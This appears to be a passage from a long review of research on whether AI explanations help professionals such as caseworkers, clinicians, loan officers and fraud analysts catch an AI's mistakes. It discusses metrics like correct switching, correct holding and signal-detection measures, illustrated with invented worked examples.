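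For a time, the tool displayed some wrong scores because of a fault that, among other things, made database queries return zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, against about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations supported these choices. Among the families investigated in this range, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

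Workers were worse at discounting scores that were too high. The discounting was clear only at the top of the scale. When the system labelled an investigation mandatory, workers went ahead with it in 66% of these cases, and in 57% of those where the correct score would not have triggered the label.

These results show that workers' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones, but not that anyone noticed the fault. Workers had listened to the call and could open the underlying records, where the right information was still available. A worker relying on these sources could have departed from a wrong score without realising it was wrong or knowing which input had caused the error.

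De-Arteaga and colleagues think explanations could have helped or hurt. If the screen had displayed the inputs, a worker might have noticed a zero where she knew the family had a long history. Or she might have trusted the summary and never opened the records. The researchers also point out that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and that newer staff might not do as well.

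Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, visited the same office to see how such decisions come about. They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them work. The disputes they describe include all four sources of disagreement:

- **A wrong input:** One family had a high score that seemed to come mainly from the records of the child's father. A call screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so he should not have been part of the calculation, and workers overrode the score.
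- **A missing fact:** Another family had a low score, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whom the tool didn't know about. Workers decided to investigate.
- **A disputed weight:** A call screener disregarded a parent's criminal record because the parent had stayed out of trouble for ten years. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who made the same argument about a prison term.
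- **A rule that does not apply:** Repeated reports can raise a family's score. Workers discounted them when they believed that the parents were reporting each other in the middle of a dispute.

Workers could verify that the father was in jail. But whether an old conviction still helps predict risk is a statistical question, and a call screener can't answer it by being certain about one parent.

The county told workers little about the model because the people in charge feared that staff would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. So workers improvised their own explanations. They guessed scores before running the tool and discussed surprising results with colleagues. Some ran the tool twice, with and without a family member, to see how much that person's records changed the score, which is a rough version of what SHAP does. The workers' guesses were often accurate, though some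 scores still baffled them.

Staff who can open the records behind a score can check it even without an explanation. Workers in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with 4,681 reported families, also had access to the past records behind the 1-to-20 risk score. They were free to ignore the score but consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

### Whether the answer becomes easier to verify

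The chest radiologists could check the AI's claim without an explanation. A paediatric radiologist with a heat map might have understood the tool better but still not known the child's true bone age. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, so describing the model's reasoning isn't enough. They also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any explanation, which would account for many of the disappointing results in experiments.

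For example, if an AI names the exit to a maze, a person has to solve the maze to know whether the answer is right, unless the AI also draws the route. Then she only has to check whether the route crosses a wall. But no explanation lets the loan officer verify today that the carpenter will default in two years. She can verify the figures behind the prediction, which is useful but doesn't establish whether he will default.

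The experiments with estate agents and finance professionals suggest that explanations can also help experts choose what to delegate. Participants saw the AI's predictions only at the end, so they could not verify any of them, but the explanations still improved their choices. This doesn't refute Fok and Weld, who discuss people who receive advice and then decide for themselves. It does mean that an expert may learn where her own judgement is weak, even from an explanation that is useless for checking a particular output.

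Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test whether the effort of checking an AI's answer affects overreliance. In the five experiments of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, participants worked with a simulated AI that suggested an exit and was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied how hard the mazes were, how hard the explanations were to follow and how much participants could earn. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when a correct one paid more. The researchers conclude that people weigh effort against reward when deciding whether to engage with an explanation, and that many explanations in earlier studies had not made checking easy enough. Mazes are an unusually favourable case, though, because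 all the evidence is on the screen and the answer is certain.

### When a check is worth its cost

The same reasoning can be written as a simple rule. A check pays when

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss from the error > cost of the check.

Suppose an insurance claims handler uses a system that recommends how much to pay for water damage. She thinks that 5% of its recommendations are wrong, and a wrong one costs the company £2,000. Phoning the plumber and looking through the photographs would reveal 60% of the mistakes and take £40 worth of her time. The expected gain from checking is 0.05 × 0.6 × £2,000 = £60, which is more than the £40 cost, so the check is worth making.

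Now the company adds a written rationale to each recommendation. The rationales are fluent and sensible, and the handler comes to believe that only 2% of the recommendations are wrong. She now expects a check to gain 0.02 × 0.6 × £2,000 = £24, which is less than £40, so she stops checking. She would stop at any estimate below about 3.3%.

If the rationales are just as convincing when the recommendation is wrong, the real error rate is still 5%, and the system makes 50 mistakes over 1,000 claims. Checking every claim would cost £40,000, catch 30 of the mistakes and save £60,000, so the company is £20,000 worse off without the checks. The handler's choice to skip them would be right if her estimate were correct.

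A different explanation could have the opposite effect. Suppose the rationale links to the page of the plumber's report that gives the cause of the leak, which cuts the cost of a check to £15. The handler would then keep checking even if she believed that only 2% of recommendations were wrong, because the expected gain of £24 would exceed the cost. A more thorough check would not be enough by itself. If it found 90% of mistakes but still cost £40, the expected gain at her 2% estimate would be only £36.

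The rule leaves out the harm a check can do when people reason their way into rejecting a good recommendation, as employees at Tapestry did. If checking leads the handler to reject 1% of the correct recommendations, at the same loss of £2,000 each, that costs 0.95 × 0.01 × £2,000 = £19 per claim. This reduces the gain from £60 to £41, which makes the check barely worthwhile.

It also matters whose money and whose time are at stake. The £2,000 is the company's, but the handler has to find time for the check and may have a daily quota to meet. The breast radiologists at Urbanside were under similar pressure, since examining a mark would have taken time from the other patients in their queue. The paediatric radiologists could take a second look quickly, but it was unlikely to settle anything because they would be looking at the same X-ray.

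### Whether people read explanations at all

Some people hardly look at an explanation, so they never weigh it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), online participants predicted which university students would drop out, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI. In part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the plainly wrong answer inside one explanation. They meant it to identify careless participants, but 87% of those shown it didn't follow it.

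These people had all passed an ordinary attention test, and participants generally did well on the task, so most were probably taking it seriously. But they had little reason to read on, because the hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with the answer everybody had already given. Across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases, and they took about half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. This fits the cost rule, since agreement makes an error seem less likely. It also means that people will rarely use an explanation to catch their own mistakes.

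Participants took about four times as long over their final decision with a written explanation as with none, but the extra time did not reliably lead to better disputes. Among participants without experience of AI, written explanations led them to abandon a wrong answer in 76.7% of the relevant cases, but also a right answer in 73.3%.

None of the participants reported a job that would make them an expert in student support, and experts with more at stake might read more carefully. But in the studies reviewed in Simkute's (2024) *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, experts found explanations frustrating and unhelpful, often because they were too technical or irrelevant to the task, and did not engage with them. Simkute also describes a growing gap between newer experts, who understand AI but know less about their field, and older ones, who know their field but understand less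 about AI. In a bank, a new loan officer might read the feature attribution easily but never think to ask about a van, while her older colleague would ask about the van but not understand the chart.

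## Measuring whether experts dispute the right outputs

Suppose a bank adds explanations to its lending system and wants to know whether its loan officers now dispute the right outputs. It can't tell from either how often their decisions were right or how often they agreed with the system. Their accuracy can rise even while they catch fewer of the system's mistakes.

### What accuracy and agreement leave out

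Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 applications. An officer who accepts every recommendation makes 80 correct decisions. So does an officer who overrides 20 recommendations, ten of them wrong and ten right. Their accuracy is the same, but the first officer caught none of the system's 20 mistakes and the second caught half. Their rates of agreement with the system do differ, at 100% and 80%, but agreement depends only on how many recommendations an officer overrides, not on which ones, as in Jakubik and colleagues' example of twelve loan applications.

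Many experiments therefore count separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this still mixes two situations. If the officer had already decided to decline the carpenter when she saw the same recommendation, her agreement shows nothing about how she handles advice. If declining was a mistake, she would have made it without the system. But if she meant to approve the loan and changed her mind because of the advice, her decision does show how she handles it. Schemmer and colleagues think this difference also matters ethically, since only in the second case did the system lead a competent person into an error.

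To measure whether experts dispute the right outputs, researchers use a method from research on human advisers. They record each person's initial decision before showing the advice, and the final decision after it.

### Two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues set aside the cases where the person and the AI started with the same answer. The remaining cases show what people do when the advice contradicts them. Schemmer and colleagues calculate one ratio for the cases where the AI was right and one for the cases where the person was right. They call these "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance", but "correct switching" and "correct holding" are easier to remember. In the form that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, the ratios are:

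correct switching = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person ended right ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

correct holding = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person ended right ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Suppose the bank tests its officers on 100 past loans and knows which borrowers repaid. The officers decide each case alone, see the system's recommendation and decide again. They do this once without explanations and once with explanations on a similar set of loans. When an officer's first answer matches the system's recommendation, she keeps it.

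| First answers | Cases | Right at the end, without explanations | Right at the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 12 | 18 |
| Only the officer right | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Neither right | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 81 |

Explanations raise correct switching from 12 of 24 cases (50%) to 18 (75%), but lower correct holding from 10 of 14 cases (71%) to 7 (50%). Accuracy rises from 78 to 81 because experts gain six correct switches and lose only three correct holds.

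The bank would probably call this a success, because the officers and the system together do better than either alone only when the officers see explanations. The officers alone would have been right 70 times and the system alone 80 times. But the officers corrected ten of the system's 20 mistakes without explanations and only seven with them. If the bank gave its officers the final say so that they would catch the system's mistakes, the explanations made them worse at that job.

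Even the share of overrides that were correct is misleading. Without explanations, officers overrode the system 22 times and were right ten times (45%). With explanations, they overrode it 13 times and were right seven times (54%). A manager who reviewed only the overrides would conclude that the officers had become better at disputing outputs, and would miss the three mistakes they no longer caught.

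Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much each error costs. Suppose the three mistakes that officers no longer catch are bad loans that lose the bank €10,000 each, and the six extra correct switches are good loans that earn it €2,000 each. The bank gains €12,000 but loses €30,000, whereas it would have gained overall if every error cost the same.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that correct switching was higher with explanations that included examples than with feature attributions alone, but correct holding was lower with examples than with no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.0% to 24.6% for the fall in correct holding.

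The two ratios leave out most cases, so they need a lot of data. In the invented test, correct holding is based on 14 loans, and a fall from ten to seven could easily be chance. Asking for a first answer may also make people more attached to it, in which case the test would understate how readily officers accept advice in their normal work. The ratios are also not a settled standard. Raees and Papangelis found that studies use different names and measures for the same outcomes, and that little research has examined whether the measures work across different fields.

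### Discrimination and readiness to accept

A smoke alarm set to react to less smoke catches more fires, but it also goes off more often for burnt toast. A better sensor could catch more fires without the extra false alarms. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two changes. A loan officer's ability to tell good advice from bad corresponds to the quality of the sensor, and her general readiness to accept advice corresponds to the setting.

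*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to cases where the advice contradicts a person's first answer. In these cases, the hit rate is the share of right advice the person follows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they follow. With only two options, the hit rate is the same as correct switching, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus correct holding.

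The theory turns these rates into a measure of discrimination, written d′, and a measure of response bias, written c. In the standard formulas, z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes 0.67:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, whether she follows nearly all of it or almost none. Her c is positive if she tends to reject advice and negative if she tends to accept it.

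In the invented test, officers without explanations have a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 29%, which gives a d′ of 0.57 and a c of 0.28. With explanations, the rates are 75% and 50%, so d′ is 0.67 and c is −0.34. The officers have gone from reluctant to ready to accept advice, but they are hardly better at telling which advice is good. Organisations ask for explanations in the hope of improving that judgement. If the officers had made the same 18 correct switches and still held their answer ten times, d′ would have risen to 1.24 and accuracy to 84.

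*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations seem to have mainly changed how readily participants accepted advice. Explanations in ordinary language raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But in one comparison, participants correctly overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

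Berger and colleagues reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether an offender would be arrested again. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it was wrong and contradicted a person's correct answer, people kept their answer 80% of the time, but when it was right and contradicted a wrong answer, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. People caught most of the AI's errors largely because they rejected most advice that contradicted them.

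Accepting advice more readily can improve people's accuracy. In one of the datasets, participants judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done better by accepting more advice, even if they were no better at telling good advice from bad. In another dataset, on book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and their response bias was already close to neutral. Accepting more advice would not have helped them much, and they could improve substantially only by getting better at telling good advice from bad.

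Four of the ten datasets also included a total of 16 versions of the task with explanations, which added about 50,000 decisions. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern in how explanations affected discrimination or reluctance to accept advice, though they note that one might expect explanations to improve discrimination and reduce reluctance.

The kind of errors an AI makes also limits how good discrimination can get. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which follow no pattern. If all of an AI's errors are random, people can do no better than always following an AI that is more accurate than they are and never following one that is less accurate. An explanation can therefore improve discrimination only if it, or the evidence it leads people to check, tends to differ between right and wrong outputs, as the highlighting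 did in Jacovi and Goldberg's invented example.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring as signal detection, which depends on whether signs of a problem are available to the person in time and whether that person can notice them. It treats intervention separately, because someone who notices a problem also needs the authority and means to act on it. The ratios don't separate monitoring from intervention. If an officer sees that a recommendation is wrong but follows it because an override needs a manager's signature, her decision counts as a failure to hold. The bank could mistake this for poor discrimination and pay for better explanations when it should change the signature rule.

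A change in readiness can also leave the usual results unchanged. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations based on accuracy and agreement don't show whether a system's design changes how much evidence people require before they decide. This could matter to a bank comparing two equally accurate designs, because one may lead to more bad loans and the other to more refusals of good borrowers.

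### An experiment with medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured both the gain and the loss from explanations. They recruited 257 medical students in their clinical years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student read 15 short cases and chose one of five treatments for each, for a total of 3,855 decisions. GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, gave the advice. It correctly answered 73.4% of the 817 exam questions from which the researchers drew the cases, while the students averaged 61.7% on a preliminary test.

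About half of the students saw only the AI's advice, and the rest also saw a written rationale for it. Before and after seeing the advice, each student divided 100 percentage points among the five treatments, and they earned more for putting more points on the right one. The paper's "accuracy" is the percentage placed on the right treatment, so a gain of six points means that students became surer of that treatment, not that they chose it in six more cases out of 100.

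When the AI was right, students ended with an average of 87.4% on the right treatment without explanations and 93.7% with them, a gain of 6.3 points. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 14.3% and 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. Since the AI was right 73.4% of the time, the net effect is

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points.

A less accurate AI would give a smaller net gain. If p is the AI's accuracy, the gain and the loss cancel out when

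p × 6.3 = (1 − p) × 4.9, so p = 4.9 ÷ (6.3 + 4.9) = 0.44.

Explanations would therefore do more harm than good for an AI that is right less than about 44% of the time, if the two effects stayed the same size. They might not, since students might well treat explanations from a much worse AI differently. A hospital is unlikely to buy a system that is usually wrong, but a system that is right 73% of the time overall might be right only 30% of the time on rare conditions. Its explanations would then do more harm than good for patients with those conditions, and the overall average would not show this.

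The calculation also weights a point gained and a point lost equally. If errors that follow wrong advice were more than about three and a half times as harmful as other errors, the net effect would be negative even at 73.4%.

The results also depended on whether the student's first choice was right. Among students who were wrong at first and then received right advice, explanations raised the final share of points on the right treatment from 74.6% to 88.4%. Among those who were right at first and then received wrong advice, explanations lowered it from 35.7% to 21.3%. The first group corresponds to correct switching and the second to correct holding, and the two effects are almost the same size, at about 14 percentage points each. But wrong advice was considerably harmful even without an explanation, since students in the second group ended with little more than a third of their points on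 the right treatment.

#### The persuasion model

Khanna and colleagues explain the results with a model of how people should update their beliefs and how explanations distort that updating. In the model, a student combines her own view with the advice according to how accurate the AI is. An explanation then multiplies the weight of the recommended treatment by exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems to her and λ is how strongly she responds to that. The language model writes its explanation to fit its recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is right, so the researchers assume that explanations seem equally good, on average, for right and wrong recommendations.

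Suppose a student puts 60% on treatment B, which is right, and 10% on each of the other four. The AI wrongly recommends A. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other four options, it picks each wrong option 6.75% of the time. The correct calculation then gives A a weight of 0.10 × 0.73 = 0.073, B a weight of 0.60 × 0.0675 = 0.041, and the other three treatments a combined weight of 0.020. The student should end with about 55% on A and 30% on B. If a fluent explanation triples A's weight to 0.219, she ends with 78% on A and 14% on B.

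The example shows that a student can reason correctly and still give up a right answer. If the AI is right more often than she is, it is sensible for her to move towards its advice, even though it sometimes misleads her. Her mistake in the model is to treat the explanation as additional evidence that the AI is right. A convincing explanation is not evidence of that if explanations of wrong answers are just as convincing.

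Khanna and colleagues also inferred from the students' answers how accurate each student seemed to think the AI was. Students who saw explanations answered as though the AI were right 88.2% of the time when it was right and 79.2% of the time when it was wrong. The paper emphasises that the first figure is 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy of 73%. But students without explanations also overestimated the AI, at 83.9% and 75.8% respectively, so explanations account for only about four of those 15 points.

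The same figures cast doubt on the paper's claim that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong. The difference in how students treated right and wrong advice was 8.1 points without explanations and 9.0 points with them, which is almost no change. The claim is based on a different measure, the overall change in a student's answers, which explanations increased more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. But students probably disagreed with the AI more often when it was wrong, so they had more room to change their answers. The results fit better with students becoming more willing to accept advice than with their becoming worse at judging it.

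Khanna and colleagues also tested whether showing the AI's uncertainty helps. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw the AI's two leading options with a probability for each. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and 6.6 points with probabilities. Both estimates have wide margins of error and the difference between them could be chance, though the paper concludes that explanations turn honest uncertainty into false confidence. Accuracy also had more room to fall among students who saw probabilities. Without explanations, they ended with 18.2% on the right treatment when the AI was wrong, against 10.4% for those who saw one recommendation, possibly because the right treatment was sometimes the AI's second option.

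In an exploratory analysis, the researchers divided students by how good their first answers were and how sure they were of them. Students who were good but unsure gained 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, for a net loss of 0.7. Students who were weak but sure of themselves gained a net 9.9 points. This is worrying for organisations that rely on experts, because a careful expert who knows that she might be wrong could be the person whom explanations help least. However, the groups are small, and the tests for differences between them gave mixed results.

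An earlier version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives different figures for the same number of students and decisions. It reports a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right, a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong, and a net gain of 3.2, but the first two figures imply a net gain of about 1.9 points and a break-even accuracy of about 52%. The earlier version also attributes the 14-point loss to students who were unsure at first, while the later one attributes it to those who were right at first. Both versions find that explanations help when the advice is right and hurt when it is wrong, but the size of the net gain is less certain than a single calculation suggests.

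The students were not yet doctors and worked from exam cases. They couldn't examine a patient or order another test, so they had few ways to check an explanation.

### The average across experiments

A 2021 conference study by Bansal and colleagues did much to change the common assumption among researchers that explanations improve decisions. Some earlier experiments had supported that assumption, but Bansal and colleagues pointed out that the gains came from experiments in which the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In that situation, anything that makes people accept more advice is likely to raise accuracy, even if they can't tell good advice from bad. Bansal and colleagues instead gave participants reviews and law-school questions, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice still helped, but adding explanations did not increase the benefit.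 Schemmer and colleagues cite the study as part of a newer line of research that tries to help people judge when to follow advice, whereas older work had mostly tried to make them follow more of it.

Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies whose findings conflict, sometimes even within a single study. Wang and Yin found that feature attributions for individual outputs helped people rely on the AI appropriately, while counterfactuals and examples had no effect. For Bansal and colleagues' study, Schemmer and colleagues list a negative effect for ordinary feature attributions and a positive effect for explanations adapted to the AI's confidence.

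The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) averages results from 33 studies in 27 articles. Across 7,706 participants, people who received AI advice with explanations were more accurate than people who received AI advice alone by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). They were more accurate than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice and very little from the explanation.

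A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically differ from the average. If test scores typically differ from the average by ten percentage points, 0.09 standard deviations is a gain of about one point. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would beat a randomly chosen person without them about 52 or 53 times in 100. For the comparison with no help, the figure would be about 64 times in 100.

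Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The average effect of explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The two averages are so close that the loss of significance isn't very important. With or without those studies, the interval is narrow enough to make a large average benefit unlikely.

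Choosing a different kind of explanation doesn't seem to solve the problem. The average was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could be due to chance. Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it fits the task, which would explain why the same type can help in one experiment and do nothing in another.

The meta-analysis covers only tasks where each decision is either right or wrong. It excludes experiments where the same people worked both with and without explanations, because practice could have affected their results. Haag also couldn't test whether the AI's accuracy or the participants' knowledge of AI made a difference, because most studies didn't report the necessary data or were too similar. Explanations could therefore clearly help in some settings and clearly harm in others, even with an average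 effect near zero.

A more basic limit is that Haag measures accuracy. The invented loan officers, who went from 78 correct decisions to 81, would count as a success by that measure even though they caught three fewer of the system's mistakes. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to record people's first answers and report separately what they did when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

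## Evidence from clinicians, inspectors, analysts and lenders

Professionals should get more out of an explanation than novices, because they have knowledge to check it against. When an AI marks the part of an X-ray that led it to diagnose pneumonia, for example, a doctor is better able than most online volunteers to tell whether that area looks like pneumonia. Only a few experiments have tested explanations on people whose work resembles the task, and their results differ widely. Explanations helped factory inspectors, slowed fraud analysts down without improving their decisions, and made optometrists more likely to follow wrong advice.

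Fok and Weld's argument about verification may explain this. If they are right, explanations should help people catch errors when a quick look at the object can show whether the AI is right, but not otherwise.

### Marks on an image

Senoner and colleagues (2024) gave heat maps to factory inspectors checking products for defects and to radiologists reading chest X-rays. Both groups performed better with heat maps than with AI advice without an explanation. For example, if the AI reports a defect and the heat map marks one corner of a circuit board, the inspector can check that corner and pass the board if he sees nothing wrong. Without the heat map, he would have to search the whole board before rejecting the advice.

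Heat maps were much less help to hospital clinicians who received bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether image explanations would protect clinicians from a biased model, as recent regulatory guidance had assumed. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

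Each clinician judged two cases alone and six with an AI's predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations.

Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Explanations therefore reduced the loss from the biased model by only about 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

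The explanations did show what was wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who realised that the model was relying on the bones could have ignored its prediction and returned to being right about 73% of the time, but few seem to have done so. A heat map over the bones isn't labelled "bone density", so clinicians may not have understood what the highlighted area meant. They may also have assumed that the model had detected something there that they couldn't see.

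Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm. This is slightly too strong, because the plausible range for the effect runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. At the upper end, explanations would have made up for more than half of the loss. But a hospital would be taking a considerable risk if it relied on explanations as its main protection against a biased model.

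A team led from Johns Hopkins University used a simpler kind of mark in an experiment published in 2024. The participants were 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Each examined eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. With the advice, some physicians saw boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the diagnosis, while others saw a typical X-ray of the diagnosed condition to compare with the patient's.

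When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes gave the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those who saw a typical X-ray. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Physicians with boxes also spent about 19 seconds per case on the advice, instead of 23, and came to agree with it faster whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", which they describe as reliance without verification. The physicians did not seem to notice the effect, since they rated the two kinds of advice about equally useful.

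Everyone in this experiment saw some explanation, so it can't show whether boxes are better or worse than advice with no explanation. Having the X-ray gave the physicians little protection against wrong advice. They had looked at it before they saw the advice and could reopen it at any time, but they still answered incorrectly in about three-quarters of the cases where the advice was wrong.

A box or other mark on an image can help a physician reject a false finding by the AI, because she can look at the marked area and see healthy tissue, but it can't show her what the AI has missed. In one case, the X-ray showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. When the AI identified the hernia, 149 of 170 physicians gave the right diagnosis. When it labeled the X-ray normal, only 10 of 48 did.

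The results also depended on expertise. When the advice was right, boxes helped radiologists more than typical X-rays did only if the AI stated low confidence, and helped other physicians more only if it stated high confidence. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence easily swayed the non-radiologists, while radiologists were especially sceptical of typical X-rays shown with low confidence. Most participants, radiologists included, were still in specialist training. Three experienced radiologists had prepared the explanations by hand, so the boxes may have been tidier than those a real system would produce.

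### Comparisons that are hard to judge

Some explanations show the expert similar cases for comparison. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), with nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor in the UK. Sonographers normally work out a foetus's age by measuring it and comparing the result with a growth chart. In this study, the participants estimated the age by eye from an ultrasound image of the head. They did this for 65 images on their own, again at least a day later with the AI's estimates, and a third time with explanations as well. The explanations highlighted parts of the image and showed parts of earlier images that the AI rated as similar.

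The clinicians' estimates were off by an average of 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days when they saw the AI's estimates, and 14.3 days when they also saw explanations. The 1.4-day improvement with explanations could easily be chance, and it could also reflect practice, because everybody saw the explanations last. The AI was off by 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its answers.

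Results also varied widely between people. Six of the ten made smaller errors when they saw explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four made larger ones, by up to 4.6 days. One of the four wrote that the explanations had made them lose interest in the algorithm's predictions, so they stopped looking at them. Another, whose error grew the most, wrote that it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its conclusion. Neither age nor clinical experience predicted who would benefit, but those who called the explanations helpful afterwards had generally improved. That differs from the ward managers who praised explanations without changing their decisions, although ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

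Almost every estimate of a foetus's age is off by a few days, so Nicolson and colleagues needed a definition of overreliance that works for numbers. They counted overreliance when a clinician moved towards the AI's estimate even though her own first estimate was closer to the truth. Suppose a foetus is 200 days old, the clinician first says 206 and the AI says 215. If she then changes her answer to 210, she has overrelied. They counted underreliance when the AI's estimate was closer and she did not move towards it.

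By this measure, clinicians treated the AI's estimate appropriately in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could again be due to chance. With explanations, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance, so the main problem was that clinicians rejected good estimates, which explanations did not reliably fix.

A sonographer can see whether two pieces of skull look alike, but not whether the likeness has anything to do with age. One participant complained that the heat maps and boxes often "bore no relationship to the test image". The clinicians' agreement that they would be comfortable using such algorithms in their own practice also fell, from 4.3 on a five-point scale before the study to 3.5 after it, though this could be a reaction to the AI's estimates as much as to the explanations.

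Optometrists may also know less than a specialist AI about glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, because they see patients first and decide whom to refer to a specialist. *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI for glaucoma* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 87 optometrists. They were right 51% of the time alone and 60% with advice from the AI, which was right 80% of the time by itself.

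Gomez and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation, and neither made the optometrists more accurate. Both kinds made participants agree more with the AI's referrals, and explanations generated after the prediction made them more likely to follow wrong ones. The AI was right four times in five, so more agreement should normally have raised accuracy. Accuracy did not rise, which suggests that much of the extra agreement was with wrong referrals.

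### Fraud analysts

Fraud analysts work from facts about an order, with no object to look at. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), worked with a large online retailer whose system gives each order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves most low-scoring orders and rejects most high-scoring ones. Analysts review the orders in between, using details such as the billing address, the location of the customer's device and the account history.

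Jesus and colleagues (2021) had already run an experiment with the retailer's three analysts and concluded that explanations made their decisions more accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated it with the same analysts and explanation methods, but made the task more like the real job. They reduced the share of fraudulent orders from half to 15%, which is the share in the orders the analysts normally review. The analysts could now pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers also measured how much money wrong decisions would cost the retailer, instead of just counting the wrong decisions.

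The cost of a mistake depends on which way it goes. The researchers assumed that when an analyst blocks a legitimate order, the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future business, worth three times the order. For a $100 order, the expected loss is

0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80.

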